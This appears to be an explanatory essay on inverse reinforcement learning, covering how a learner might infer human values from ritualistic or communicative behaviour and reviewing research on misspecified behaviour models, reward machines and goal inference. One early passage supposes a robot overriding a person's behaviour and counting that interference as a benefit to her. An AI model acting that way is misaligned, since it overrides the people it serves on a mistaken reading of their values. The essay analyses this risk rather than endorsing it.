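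Asking her about her values doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and the learner needs a rule for how answers depend on values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change even with the order of the questions.

The two accounts predict the same behaviour each evening but differ on whether she needs help. If each act has a reward, she is already doing the best thing and needs no help. If the gesture is an empty script and she would rather spare her back, a robot helps her by persuading her to stop. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot able to override a person's behaviour gains by doing so whenever it models her as less than fully rational. A robot that mistakes a valued ritual for an empty script would therefore count its interference as a benefit to her.

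### Testing the argument

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A contrived language could express the right pair as the single character "0" and make every other pair enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to languages in which the few operations they use, such as adding a minus sign or searching for a maximum, are short, though how short is a matter of intuition.

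Hypotheses of "comparable complexity" can still have very different prior probabilities. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so if two minus signs add ten bits, the right pair starts out about 1,000 times as probable as its opposite. But this advantage depends on the language in which the hypotheses are written. Many engineers write costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, and in their notation the reversed pair is shorter. A designer who relies on this advantage has therefore built an assumption about people into the choice of language.

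A more serious problem is that the sensible pair could be complicated without being more complicated than the alternatives. The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but it doesn't rule out that the sensible pair is the shortest. Human behaviour is complicated too, and if something like a planner and a reward really produces it, then describing them may be the shortest way to generate it. The evidence about biases and the long failure to find a theory of rationality show only that the sensible pair is hard to write down. The argument might also apply too widely. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics just because one could always propose an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that happens.

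That reply has some force against the general conjecture, although a robot that must act on the reward can't ignore the difference between rival pairs, as a physicist who only wants predictions can. The reply is much weaker for ritual. "She wants to get to work" explains every turn a commuter makes and predicts her detour when a road closes, whereas a script with no goal behind it has to list each turn. With the dish, adding a goal may not shorten the explanation, because "she follows this script" and "she likes doing these acts" both need the list of acts and very little else.

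Armstrong and Mindermann raise the objection that people routinely judge one another's preferences and often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as to machines, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

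Their example is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house that only four tens can beat, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. If she wants his money, she has judged from the cards that four tens are improbable. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win big, she has judged from his manner that he holds them. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same call. Looking inside Alice's head to see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's face could settle which reward she has, but only if we also assume which process in her brain is the estimate and what it estimates.

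Agreement between people is evidence that normative assumptions exist, but it may be weakest for ritual, where it is most needed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Assumptions that work within one community might mislead an outsider watching another's ceremonies. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conclude that a designer must either assume a behavioural model or learn one from people whose rewards are already known.

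### Which errors each behavioural model tolerates

Any assumed behavioural model will be wrong to some degree, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate define this precisely. Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the one that produces the behaviour. Given unlimited data, the learner infers some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R∗), where R∗ is the true reward. The model f is robust to g if every such R_H is equivalent to R∗. The definition also requires that f give an equivalent reward when it is correct, that g differ from f, and that g never produce behaviour that is impossible under f.

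Two rewards are equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; the ranking is not guaranteed even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as every action has some chance and the optimal actions are the most frequent | A wrong β only |
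| Maximum causal entropy | A condition with no simple description | A wrong weight α only |

By the weaker standard, assuming Boltzmann rationality can work even when the assumption is inaccurate. For example, a woman might be careful at work and careless at home, so that no single β describes her. With unlimited data, a learner that assumed one β would still recover the right optimal policies, as long as she chose the best action more often than any other in both places.

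A dominant ritual breaks that condition if its acts carry no reward. Suppose that in some state the woman performs the ritual act 95% of the time, though it takes effort and gives her nothing. The Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so some reward function R_H matches her 95% exactly. In that model the most frequent action is always the best one, so the learner infers that the ritual act is optimal, when by her true reward she would do better to skip it. If she does value the act, the same inference from the same data is correct. Her behaviour cannot show which account of her ceremony is true, so it cannot show whether the guarantee holds.

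The outcome can also depend on how the designer describes the state. If a family performs an unrewarded act every Friday and the state does not record the day, the act appears on about 14% of evenings. The efficient alternative is then the most frequent choice, and the condition holds. If the state includes the day of the week, the ritual is the most frequent choice on Fridays, and the condition fails. But if the family does value the Friday act, leaving out the day causes the opposite error, because the learner treats something they care about as an occasional slip.

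All this assumes that the designer's list of possible rewards includes one for the act. If it does not, no R_H reproduces the behaviour, the theorem does not apply, and a fitted β falls to zero.

Skalse and Abate also find that almost no behavioural model is robust to a wrong transition function τ or a wrong discount rate γ. The result about γ surprised them, since researchers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. The result about τ bears on rituals that rest on a mistaken belief, such as a rain dance. A learner that uses the real transition function is not guaranteed to infer what the dancer wants, even if she otherwise plans perfectly.

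These tests are strict, since a reward fails if its optimal policies differ from the true ones in a single state. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the theorems as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always yields a wrong reward. That is true by this standard, but the reward may not be badly wrong. Skalse and Abate expect that small errors in τ or γ would leave the optimal policies similar. They propose measuring the distance between the true and inferred rewards instead, and they returned to the subject in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

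### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also study distance, comparing the error in the inferred reward with the error in the behavioural model. They describe a reward by a list of numbers θ and suppose that the learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely under its assumed policy. They measure the error in the behavioural model by KL divergence, which is 0 when the assumed policy matches the person's actual policy and grows as the assumed policy gives less probability to what the person actually does.

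Their first result applies to any problem with continuous actions, such as steering by any angle, and to any assumed model and set of demonstrations. There is always a true policy that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one, in every state and for every reward, yet makes the learner's squared error in θ more than half the largest possible value. The construction raises the probability of exactly the demonstrated actions until each is the person's most likely choice. Because there are infinitely many angles, a narrow enough spike in probability barely changes the overall distribution, but the learner sees only the actions where these spikes occur.

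Hong and colleagues regard such a person as contrived. She would be likely to steer at precisely 12.3 degrees and very unlikely to steer at 12.4. They rule her out by assuming that policies are strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Informally, raising the reward for chocolate should never make a person who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected error is then at most proportional to the error in the model:

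E‖θ̃ − θ∗‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence over the states the person visits)

Here θ∗ is the true reward and θ̃ the inferred one. The paper's experiments used simulated biases in small grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, as well as demonstrations by real people. Small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward in these experiments. The paper concedes that some simple navigation problems violate log-concavity.

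A ritual can look like a small error of the kind this bound covers. Suppose a woman always performs an act that the assumed model gives a 1% chance. The divergence in that state is ln 100, or about 4.6. If she spends a fiftieth of her time in such states and the model is right elsewhere, the average divergence is about 0.09.

But if she is following a script regardless of reward, she violates the assumption behind the bound. The probability of her act is then the same for every θ, so its logarithm is flat. The log-concavity assumption requires a downward curve in every state, so a single scripted state is enough to break it. This follows from the definition, though Hong and colleagues do not discuss such a case. The bound then offers no assurance about her, although the actual error might still be small. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one θ fits the behaviour best under the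 true model, so their results do not address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

### When irrational behaviour is informative

*Human irrationality* found that a person's bias, if modelled correctly, can make their reward easier to infer. The researchers simulated rational planning and eight departures from it, including short-sightedness, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and random error, in 20 randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. Every departure except loss aversion had at least one setting at which a learner with the correct model inferred the reward better than it could from perfectly rational behaviour.

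The reason is clearest in their driving simulation, where a driver with one of four possible reward settings has to merge. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges in much the same way under all four, so her driving reveals almost nothing about which one she has. If she plans only three steps ahead, she leaves the road to overtake when she cares enough about speed and merges normally otherwise. Fully identifying one of four equally likely rewards takes 1.386 nats of information (the natural logarithm of 4). The short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied 0.696 nats, about half of that, and the far-sighted driver's supplied 0.004.

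Behaviour is informative about the reward to the extent that a different reward would have changed it. *Human irrationality* measures this as the mutual information between the reward and the policy. It proves that in some problems rational behaviour gives no information about the reward, while the behaviour of a particular irrational planner reveals it completely.

In a scripted ritual, the woman might move the dish in the same way whatever she valued. The mutual information between the gesture and her values would then be zero, and even a perfect model of her could not help the learner infer her values from the gesture. The model would still keep the learner from inferring a reward without evidence, so the prior would stay unchanged. Modelling her correctly can teach the learner something about her values only if she would stop making the gesture once she no longer valued it.

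The simulations also suggest that a rough model of the bias may be good enough. Learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did learners that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. A designer who knew that an act was ceremonial might therefore not need the details, though nobody has tested this.

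The researchers used simulations partly because a test on real people would be circular. To check an inferred reward, an experimenter needs to know the true one, and would have to infer it from people's behaviour or self-reports using some theory of their biases. A mistake in that theory would go unnoticed. Any future test on recorded ritual will face the same difficulty.

### Demonstrators whom a nearby reward explains

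*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives one of the more reassuring bounds for imperfect demonstrators. The true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ. The expert's behaviour need not fit θ, but it must fit some nearby weights θ̃, and the same θ̃ must account for it in every environment where the learner watches. The loss from acting on the learned reward in one of those environments is then, up to a constant factor,

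estimation error + ε

where ε is the most that the expert herself loses, in any of them, by following θ̃ instead of θ. This is the bias that more demonstrations cannot remove, so the learned reward ends up doing roughly as well as the expert. If her only fault is that she is more or less random than the learner assumes, the bound on ε grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 10% error in β costs very little.

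How much this covers depends on the meaning of "nearby". The permitted distance between θ̃ and θ is 1/(ηBH(H + 1)), where H is the number of steps in a demonstration, B is the largest size a feature can have in one step, and η plays the role of β. The features of two sequences of H steps can differ by at most 2HB. In an environment without chance, moving from θ to θ̃ therefore changes the logarithm of the odds between any two sequences by at most

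η × 2HB × 1/(ηBH(H + 1)) = 2/(H + 1)

For a demonstration of ten steps this is about 0.18, which multiplies the odds by no more than 1.2.

A firmly established ritual with no reward lies far outside that range. Suppose a ten-step ceremony and an equally tiring alternative are worth the same to a person, so her true reward predicts even odds between them. If she performs the ceremony 98% of the time, the odds are 49 to 1. No nearby reward can explain this, so the lemma gives no guarantee about her, although the loss might still be small if she gives up little by performing the ceremony. If she values the acts themselves and the listed features include them, the reward can explain her behaviour without treating it as a mistake.

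## Treating the movements themselves as the goal

A designer will list the acts of a ritual among the possible rewards only if she has already guessed that someone might value them. People seem to make this guess unprompted. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, showed adults short animations of a character and asked what he intended. When he moved deliberately but to no visible purpose, many answered that he meant to make those movements. Schachner and Carey call this a movement-based goal, as opposed to an external goal, such as reaching an object or a place, for which the movements are only a means.

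### Three experiments with a cartoon character

In the first experiment, Tim jumped, slid left and back, jumped, slid right and back, then jumped and slid left again. For 26 participants, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, so that the same movements sorted the balls by colour. All 26 said he was sorting balls, and none named the movements as his goal. The other 102 saw him move in an empty space, and 50 of them said he intended the movements themselves. Thirty-three, including seven of those 50, thought he had an external goal, such as reaching something out of sight. Fewer thought he was dancing, exercising or entertaining someone, and only two said he had no intention.

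People might describe the movements only because they have nothing else to write, so Schachner and Carey also tested what participants expected next. They replayed the animation with one extra movement, to the left or to the right. A move to the right continued the pattern, while a move to the left went toward the box where the last unsorted ball belonged. Among participants who had watched the scene without balls or boxes, 36 of the 43 who had named movements and no external goal expected the pattern to continue. Of the 26 who had named only an external goal, 15 did, which is no better than chance. In the group that saw balls and boxes, only 2 of 26 expected the pattern to continue.

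The second experiment varied whether Tim moved on purpose. Of 30 people who saw him move by himself, 14 named the movements as his goal. Another 30 saw him follow the same path while asleep and pushed by a mechanical object. None of them named the movements, and 27 said that he intended to sleep. Schachner and Carey then asked everyone what Tim was keeping secret, which nobody could know. If people named movements whenever they had no answer, they should have done so here, but nobody did, and 42 of the 60 said that they did not know or that there was no secret.

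The third experiment tested two rival explanations. One, proposed by Legare and Whitehouse in 2011, was that an action draws attention to its exact movements when it leaves the world unchanged. The other was that objects in the scene had distracted people from the movements in the earlier experiments. Schachner and Carey therefore kept the objects constant. Tim always held a star, and there was always a box with a star on it. There were five groups of 30 people. One group saw him jump towards the box, another saw him jump towards it and away again, and so on up to five stretches of jumping.

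| What Tim did | Named the movements as the goal | Named an external goal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Towards, away | 10 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Towards, away, towards | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Towards, away, towards, away | 13 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | 10 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

Tim ended where he began in the second and fourth rows but not in the third and fifth. Neither this nor more repetition made a reliable difference to the rate. It rose only once, when he first turned back and his path stopped being an efficient way to reach the box. Schachner and Carey conclude that people infer a movement-based goal when an action is clearly intentional but is not an efficient means to any plausible external goal.

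The right-hand column shows, however, that external goals were at least slightly more common than movement-based ones in every row, even after five stretches of jumping. Some participants thought he was teasing the box, or that he wanted to reach it but was scared. So people will often invent an external purpose before they accept that the movements themselves are the goal.

These results show how American adults recruited online interpret a cartoon. They can't show that the interpretation is correct, because Tim has no goals. None of the three experiments included a case like the man who circles a table three times and then shelves his book, who reaches an external goal but wastefully. Schachner and Carey expect observers to attribute two goals to such a person, one for the movements and one for the outcome.

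### Why movement-based goals are a last resort

Schachner and Carey explain the pattern with a principle of Bayesian inference. When two hypotheses both fit an observation, the observation gives more support to the one that allows fewer other observations. Suppose a computer prints either even numbers or powers of two, and it prints 16 and 64. Both hypotheses fit, but if the computer were printing even numbers, it would be a coincidence that both were powers of two.

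The class of all movement-based goals fits every possible movement, so observing any particular movement does not support the class. A single goal within it, such as "jump, slide left, jump, slide right", is very specific, but there are so many such goals that each has a tiny prior probability.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a person could perform any of 10,000 sequences of movements. The observer gives a prior of 0.9 to random movement, under which all 10,000 are equally likely. She spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 10,000 movement-based goals, one for each sequence, so each gets 0.00001. A person with such a goal performs the sequence without error. After the observer has seen one sequence, the two explanations compare as follows:

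random movement: 0.9 × 1/10,000 = 0.00009

the matching goal: 0.00001 × 1 = 0.00001

The odds are 9 to 1 for randomness, exactly where they began. Whatever the person had done, one goal would have fitted it. Then the person performs the identical sequence again:

random movement: 0.9 × (1/10,000)² = 0.000000009

the matching goal: 0.00001 × 1 × 1 = 0.00001

The odds are now about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the movement-based goal. They would still be about 900 to 1 if the person got the sequence right nine times in ten.

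An external goal is much harder to rule out than random movement. Suppose we move 0.1 of the prior from random movement to the goal of sorting the balls, and only one sequence sorts them efficiently. Sorting then predicts that sequence as well as the matching movement-based goal does, but its prior is 0.1 rather than 0.00001. Sorting is therefore 10,000 times as probable, and repetition doesn't change that ratio because both goals predict every repeat. This fits the first experiment, in which nobody who saw the balls named the movements as the goal. Schachner and Carey offer the Bayesian account as a reason for such results but did not fit a numerical model to their data.

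In the calculation, repetition matters only because it rules out random movement. This is consistent with the third experiment, where repetition made no difference, because 150 of the 154 people in it had already judged Tim's actions intentional. Schachner and Carey suggest that pattern and repetition matter mainly as evidence of intention. They also matter because someone who keeps going back the way he came is probably not trying to get to any one place.

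Repetition also does not show why the person repeats the sequence. A script followed for no reward predicts the repeats just as well as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate reward for each act. "Movement-based goal" in this calculation therefore means only that something fixes the sequence, and saying that the person values the sequence requires a further assumption.

### Rewards that depend on history

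An IRL algorithm can represent a sequence of movements as the goal only if its reward function can depend on the sequence. The usual reward function is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. It can't specify that a worshipper should circle the temple seven times and then stop unless the state includes a count of the circuits.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. They prove that, for each of these, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward captures. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any of the four directions but must then keep to the one it chose.

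Their simplest interesting example translates easily into a ceremony. Suppose a family's custom is to take the bread with one hand and the cup with the other. Either hand may take the bread, but the same hand may never take both. Let the reward for each act depend only on the object and the hand. Both permitted arrangements should earn the highest possible total:

bread left + cup right = highest total

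bread right + cup left = highest total

If we add the two lines and regroup the terms, the totals for the two forbidden arrangements also sum to twice the highest total. Neither can exceed the highest, so both must equal it. Any reward that makes both permitted arrangements best therefore makes the forbidden ones equally good.

Abel and colleagues sampled sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards failed to capture some of the sets. The problem remains even when the designer can also choose the discount rate. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward when one exists and reports when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that their theorem rests on one counterexample for each type of task, and it derives exact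 conditions for three narrower classes.

All these results assume a fixed description of the state. If the state also records which hand took the bread, an ordinary reward can penalise using that hand for the cup. A designer could even include the whole history in the state, so that the reward could distinguish any sequence from any other. But Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn a general reward over histories, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With five possible actions, there are about 95 trillion histories of 20 steps.

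### A small machine that remembers what matters

A reward machine is a small automaton that keeps only as much of the history as is needed to determine the reward. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail to an office, which takes two nodes. In the first node nothing earns a reward, but collecting the mail moves the machine to the second, where delivery can earn one.

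Formally, the machine is a tuple (U, u_I, AP, δ_u, δ_r). U is a finite set of nodes, and u_I is the node where the machine starts. AP is a list of events, and a labelling function indicates which event is happening. The function δ_u gives the next node for each node and event, and δ_r gives the reward.

If a detector reports at each step whether the man with the book has completed a circuit, reached the shelf, or done neither, five nodes are enough.

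| Node | He completes a circuit | He reaches the shelf | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circuits yet | Go to "one circuit" | Go to "over" | Stay |
| One circuit | Go to "two circuits" | Go to "over" | Stay |
| Two circuits | Go to "three circuits" | Go to "over" | Stay |
| Three circuits | Go to "over" | Reward of 10, go to "over" | Stay |
| Over | Stay | Stay | Stay |

On an ordinary morning, the machine moves through the first four nodes and gives a reward of 10 when he reaches the shelf. His effort subtracts 8, as before, leaving a total of 2. If he walks straight to the shelf, his total is −2. A fourth circuit takes more effort and loses him the 10, so a robot acting on this reward has no reason to recommend one, unlike the robot that had learned to value the floor.

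To use the machine in IRL, the learner treats each pair of location and node as one state. Standing by the table after two circuits is then a different state from standing there after three. The reward is Markov over these pairs, so the standard formulas apply again.

A related approach learns a task specification, a rule that a whole history either satisfies or violates. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) searches a pool of candidate specifications for the one that is most probable given the demonstrations. Such a rule suits ceremonies that count only when performed correctly. It suits others less well, since a person may mind a wrong word in a prayer much less than a missing prayer.

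Finite machines can represent sequences, loops and conditions, but not a rule that needs unbounded memory. If a custom requires someone to close as many gates on the way out as she opened on the way in, a machine with a fixed number of nodes can represent it only up to some maximum number of gates.

### Learning the machine from behaviour

Even with only five nodes, three events and two possible rewards, the table has 15 entries with ten possible values each, so there are 10¹⁵ possible machines (many of them equivalent). Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, search such a space using behaviour alone. Each observation consists of a location, the events so far and the action taken. The algorithm runs the events through a candidate machine to find the current node, then uses the Boltzmann rule to compute the probability of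 the action.

The method searches for the best machine by simulated annealing. It starts from a random machine, changes a few entries at random and keeps the change if the new machine scores better. It sometimes keeps a worse machine to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on. The prior favours entries that give no reward and entries that leave the machine in its current state.

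Topper and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In one, an agent has to reach a charging station and must first fetch a towel if it gets wet. In the other two, it brings coffee to an office. The algorithm tried between 1,000 and 10,000 machines out of millions. An agent trained on the inferred reward matched the demonstrator in the first world and beat it in the other two (0.68 against 0.55, and 2.0 against 1.37), which was possible because the researchers had made the demonstrator noisy. However, they gave the algorithm the machine's number of nodes, its possible rewards and the relevant events in advance. They also gave it between 100 and 1,000 episodes, far more than 20 mornings.

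In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study how much behaviour can reveal about the machine in principle, assuming that the events are known and that the demonstrator fits the maximum-entropy model exactly. If a person acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. By the table, the man sets off round it again after two circuits but heads for the shelf after three, so the machine must distinguish two circuits from three. The algorithm collects all such pairs, finds the smallest machine consistent with them and then fits the rewards by ordinary IRL.

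Histories of length |S| × u² are provably long enough for the learner to recover a machine that yields the same behaviour as the true one, where |S| is the number of locations and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. Much shorter histories can be enough in practice. For a robot that patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 squares, the formula gives 256 steps, but six were enough.

In another of their examples, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets a single small reward and nothing more. Either way, its later actions make no difference to its reward, so it moves at random. More than 1,000 four-node machines fit this behaviour, as does one with only three nodes, so the behaviour doesn't show which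 machine is correct. A ceremony could pose the same problem. If a family goes home in the same way after a perfect ceremony and a spoiled one, their later behaviour won't show which mistakes spoil it.

Ritual is also hard to learn from because it varies so little. In Shehab and colleagues' model, the demonstrator's choices are partly random, so a long enough record contains every possible history. The man with the book never makes one circuit or four. A learner that sees only his usual mornings has no evidence about what he would do if interrupted, such as starting again or carrying on from where he stopped.

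An optional shortcut in their method would also be a problem here. It assumes that how long a stage lasts doesn't matter, so an event that takes the machine into a node can't also take it out. In the patrol example, this assumption reduced the number of pairs to check from 168,341 to 7,264. But the five-node machine above violates it, because completing a circuit takes the machine into "one circuit" and completing another takes it out. With the shortcut, counting circuits would require extra nodes for the gaps between them.

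Someone must also decide in advance which events to detect, such as a circuit. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) instead learn the events and the machine together from raw state sequences, and they prove that the same length of history is enough. In one version of the method, they also ask the demonstrator how chosen histories would continue. Asking the man with the book such a question could supply the missing evidence about interrupted mornings. They tested the method only in grid worlds.

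### What the movements have in common

If a learner can assign reward to any sequence of movements, it can explain any behaviour, so a perfect fit doesn't show that it has learned anything beyond the movements it observed. This becomes a practical problem when the behaviour has to be carried out in a different room.

The man's table has four squares of floor around it, so three circuits take 12 steps. Suppose the family buys a larger table with eight squares around it. If he cares about making three circuits, he will take 24 steps. If he cares about taking 12 steps, he will stop halfway through the second circuit. If he cares about tracing the old path over the floor, the new table may be in his way. A machine that assumes any one of these goals fits the first 20 mornings perfectly. Schachner and Carey's participants disagreed in a similar way about Tim. Some said that he wanted to jump and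 slide, others that he wanted to move in a predictable pattern, and others only that he wanted to move around.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is another reason to expect problems when a reward is transferred between environments.

The Bayesian preference for specific hypotheses can make this worse. Suppose the man could start at any of four corners and go in either direction, which gives eight ways to make three circuits. If he cares only about making three circuits and picks among the eight ways at random, each has a probability of 1/8. A goal that also specifies the corner and the direction predicts his actual path with certainty. Each morning that he repeats this path multiplies the odds in favour of the more specific goal by 8, and after 20 mornings the evidence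 outweighs any reasonable prior against it. But he may start at that corner only because it is nearest the door. A learner that ignores such reasons will infer that he values every detail he repeats.

A designer can limit this by restricting the events so that the machine cannot refer to corners, but then she is the one deciding whether direction matters. If it does, as in many circling customs, the learner can no longer find that out.

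### Finding the goal by guessing

Searching all possible goals takes a lot of computation, and several methods use the demonstrations to narrow the search. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the computation needed to evaluate task specifications from exponential to polynomial in the length of an episode. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) then used demonstrations to guide a search through classes of automata too large to enumerate, though with only a few predefined basic events.

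People cannot be checking every possible goal either. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, model how they might manage, using a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks and an observer guesses the word. The blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 English words. At each move, their algorithm

- proposes a few words that would complete the letters stacked so far, using the frequencies of letter sequences in English;
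- simulates how a roughly rational person would spell each word, and weights the word by how well this predicts the moves;
- reweights its earlier guesses in the light of the new move, and keeps a small sample of the whole collection.

If someone puts an *i* on top of *nk*, the word *pink* comes to mind. If she then puts a *t* on the *p*, *pink* becomes unlikely, because she would have to take the *t* off again to use the *p*.

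The researchers measured how closely the algorithm's guesses overlapped with those of 100 people, with 1 being a perfect match. The algorithm scored between 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.31 for checking every word and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposing words without simulating any plans. One half of the participants matched the other half at 0.44. The differences between the methods are small, but the algorithm needed far less computation than checking every word. It matched people best when it kept only two guesses.

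The method would make part of the search easy for ritual. Only one of the 10,000 movement-based goals in the earlier calculation fits what the person did, and a learner can propose it by copying the sequence it has just seen. Copying would not unfairly favour that goal, because the algorithm divides each goal's weight by the probability of proposing it. If the algorithm proposes the copied sequence half the time, the goal's weight after one sighting is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. Averaged over all proposals, the weight is 0.00001, the same as in a full search.

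The learner has to include the movements themselves among the possible goals. If it considers only external goals, the weighting step can only pick the least bad of them, and the learner infers a false goal, as some of Schachner and Carey's participants did when they decided that Tim was teasing a box.

Proposing the right generalisation is harder. "Three circuits" and "12 steps" both summarise the same path, and the path gives no reason to prefer one. In the word game, the algorithm used English letter frequencies to suggest plausible completions, but a learner watching an unfamiliar ceremony has no equivalent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to use large language models to obtain statistics about which subgoals go together. That might help with ceremonies that people have written about at length, but probably less with one man's private routine.

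If the learner proposed both summaries, the first morning with the larger table would distinguish them, because one predicts 24 crossings and the other 12. But the 20 identical mornings before it would have favoured the most specific goals. A learner that kept only two guesses might have dropped "three circuits" long before, and would then have to propose it again.

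## Reading the action as a message

A person may also perform an apparently pointless act to change what someone else believes. The woman who moves the empty dish, for example, might be telling her sister that their quarrel is over. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, call this a belief-directed goal and distinguish it from an instrumental goal, which is about the physical world. One action can serve both. A father who slowly ties his daughter's shoes wants them tied and wants her to learn how.

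### A reward for what someone else believes

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, model a teacher who earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus whenever the learner becomes more confident of the truth. With effort written separately, the utility of an act is

U = practical benefit − effort + κ × [b_after(m) − b_before(m)]

Here m is the message, b(m) is the probability the observer assigns to it, and κ is how much the person cares about getting it across.

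Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving the dish has no practical benefit, takes 1 unit of effort, and raises the sister's confidence that the quarrel is over from 0.3 to 0.9. If κ is 5, the utility is −1 + 5 × 0.6 = 2. If doing nothing has a utility of 0 and β is 1, the woman moves the dish about 88% of the time. When her sister is away, the last term disappears, the utility is −1, and she moves it about 27% of the time.

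To infer the woman's goals from this gesture, a learner has to work out what the sister would conclude from it, and then which message would have made it worth the effort. Ho and colleagues model the observer in layers. A "literal" observer assumes that people act only for practical ends. A communicator chooses her action by predicting what a literal observer would conclude, and a "pragmatic" observer interprets the action knowing that she chose it this way.

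Milli and Dragan give an example in which a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is simply going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, whereas a person who is teaching always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. The probability that the grass is allowed falls to 1/3 if the robot assumes she is simply going somewhere, and to 0 if it assumes she is teaching. Wrongly assuming that she is teaching therefore makes the robot too sure that the grass is forbidden, while wrongly assuming that she is simply going somewhere leaves it less sure than it should be.

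Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to an experiment by Butler and Markman, in which an adult tidying a table put a magnetic block on some paperclips. Four-year-olds explored the block more if the adult had first said "Look, watch this". If he placed it deliberately without addressing them, they explored no more than when he seemed to drop it. In the model, a literal observer treats the deliberate placement as noise because it doesn't help with tidying, while a pragmatic observer explains it as an attempt to inform.

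This reasoning needs some literal evidence to start from. Walking on grass is evidence that it is allowed, but moving an empty dish is evidence about a quarrel only if the sisters already share an understanding of what it means. Ho and colleagues discuss a similar case from a study by Hernik and Csibra, in which an adult addressed infants while using a new tool that had no effect. The infants formed no detectable expectation about the tool. They could tell that the adult was communicating, but his action gave them no literal evidence to interpret.

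### How people recognise a message

People have to notice that an action is a message before they can decode it. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* that people expect communicators to show quickly that they are not trying to change the physical world. A thumbs-up does this well because hardly anyone makes that shape while doing something practical.

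Their model adds up how well every possible practical goal explains a movement:

p(W | a) ∝ Σ_g p(a | g) p(g | W) p(W)

W is the hypothesis that the person is acting on the world, a is the movement so far, and g is one of the places she might be heading for. The lower the result, the more the movement looks like a message. They also use a simpler measure, which they call rarity:

r = 1 − (shortest distance from start to end) / (distance travelled)

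A straight walk scores 0, and a walk that returns to its start scores 1. The man who circles a table before shelving his book would score 0.75 if his effort is proportional to distance, because his route takes 8 units and the direct one takes 2. The simpler measure counts every detour, whereas the full model allows for some. For example, someone who zigzags towards a door is inefficient, but wanting to reach the door still explains her path.

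In the first three studies, Americans watched a dot move for seven seconds. The dot represented an anthropologist on an island who was either working or signalling to a helicopter overhead. Thirty people rated 23 paths from 1 (definitely not communicating) to 7 (definitely communicating), and another 30 did the same in a repeat of the study. The average ratings correlated with rarity at 0.80 and 0.87. Ratings also rose when the dot retraced a path more times over the same total distance. But the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 when winding lakes forced the anthropologist to follow a path, so people were not judging by the path's shape alone.

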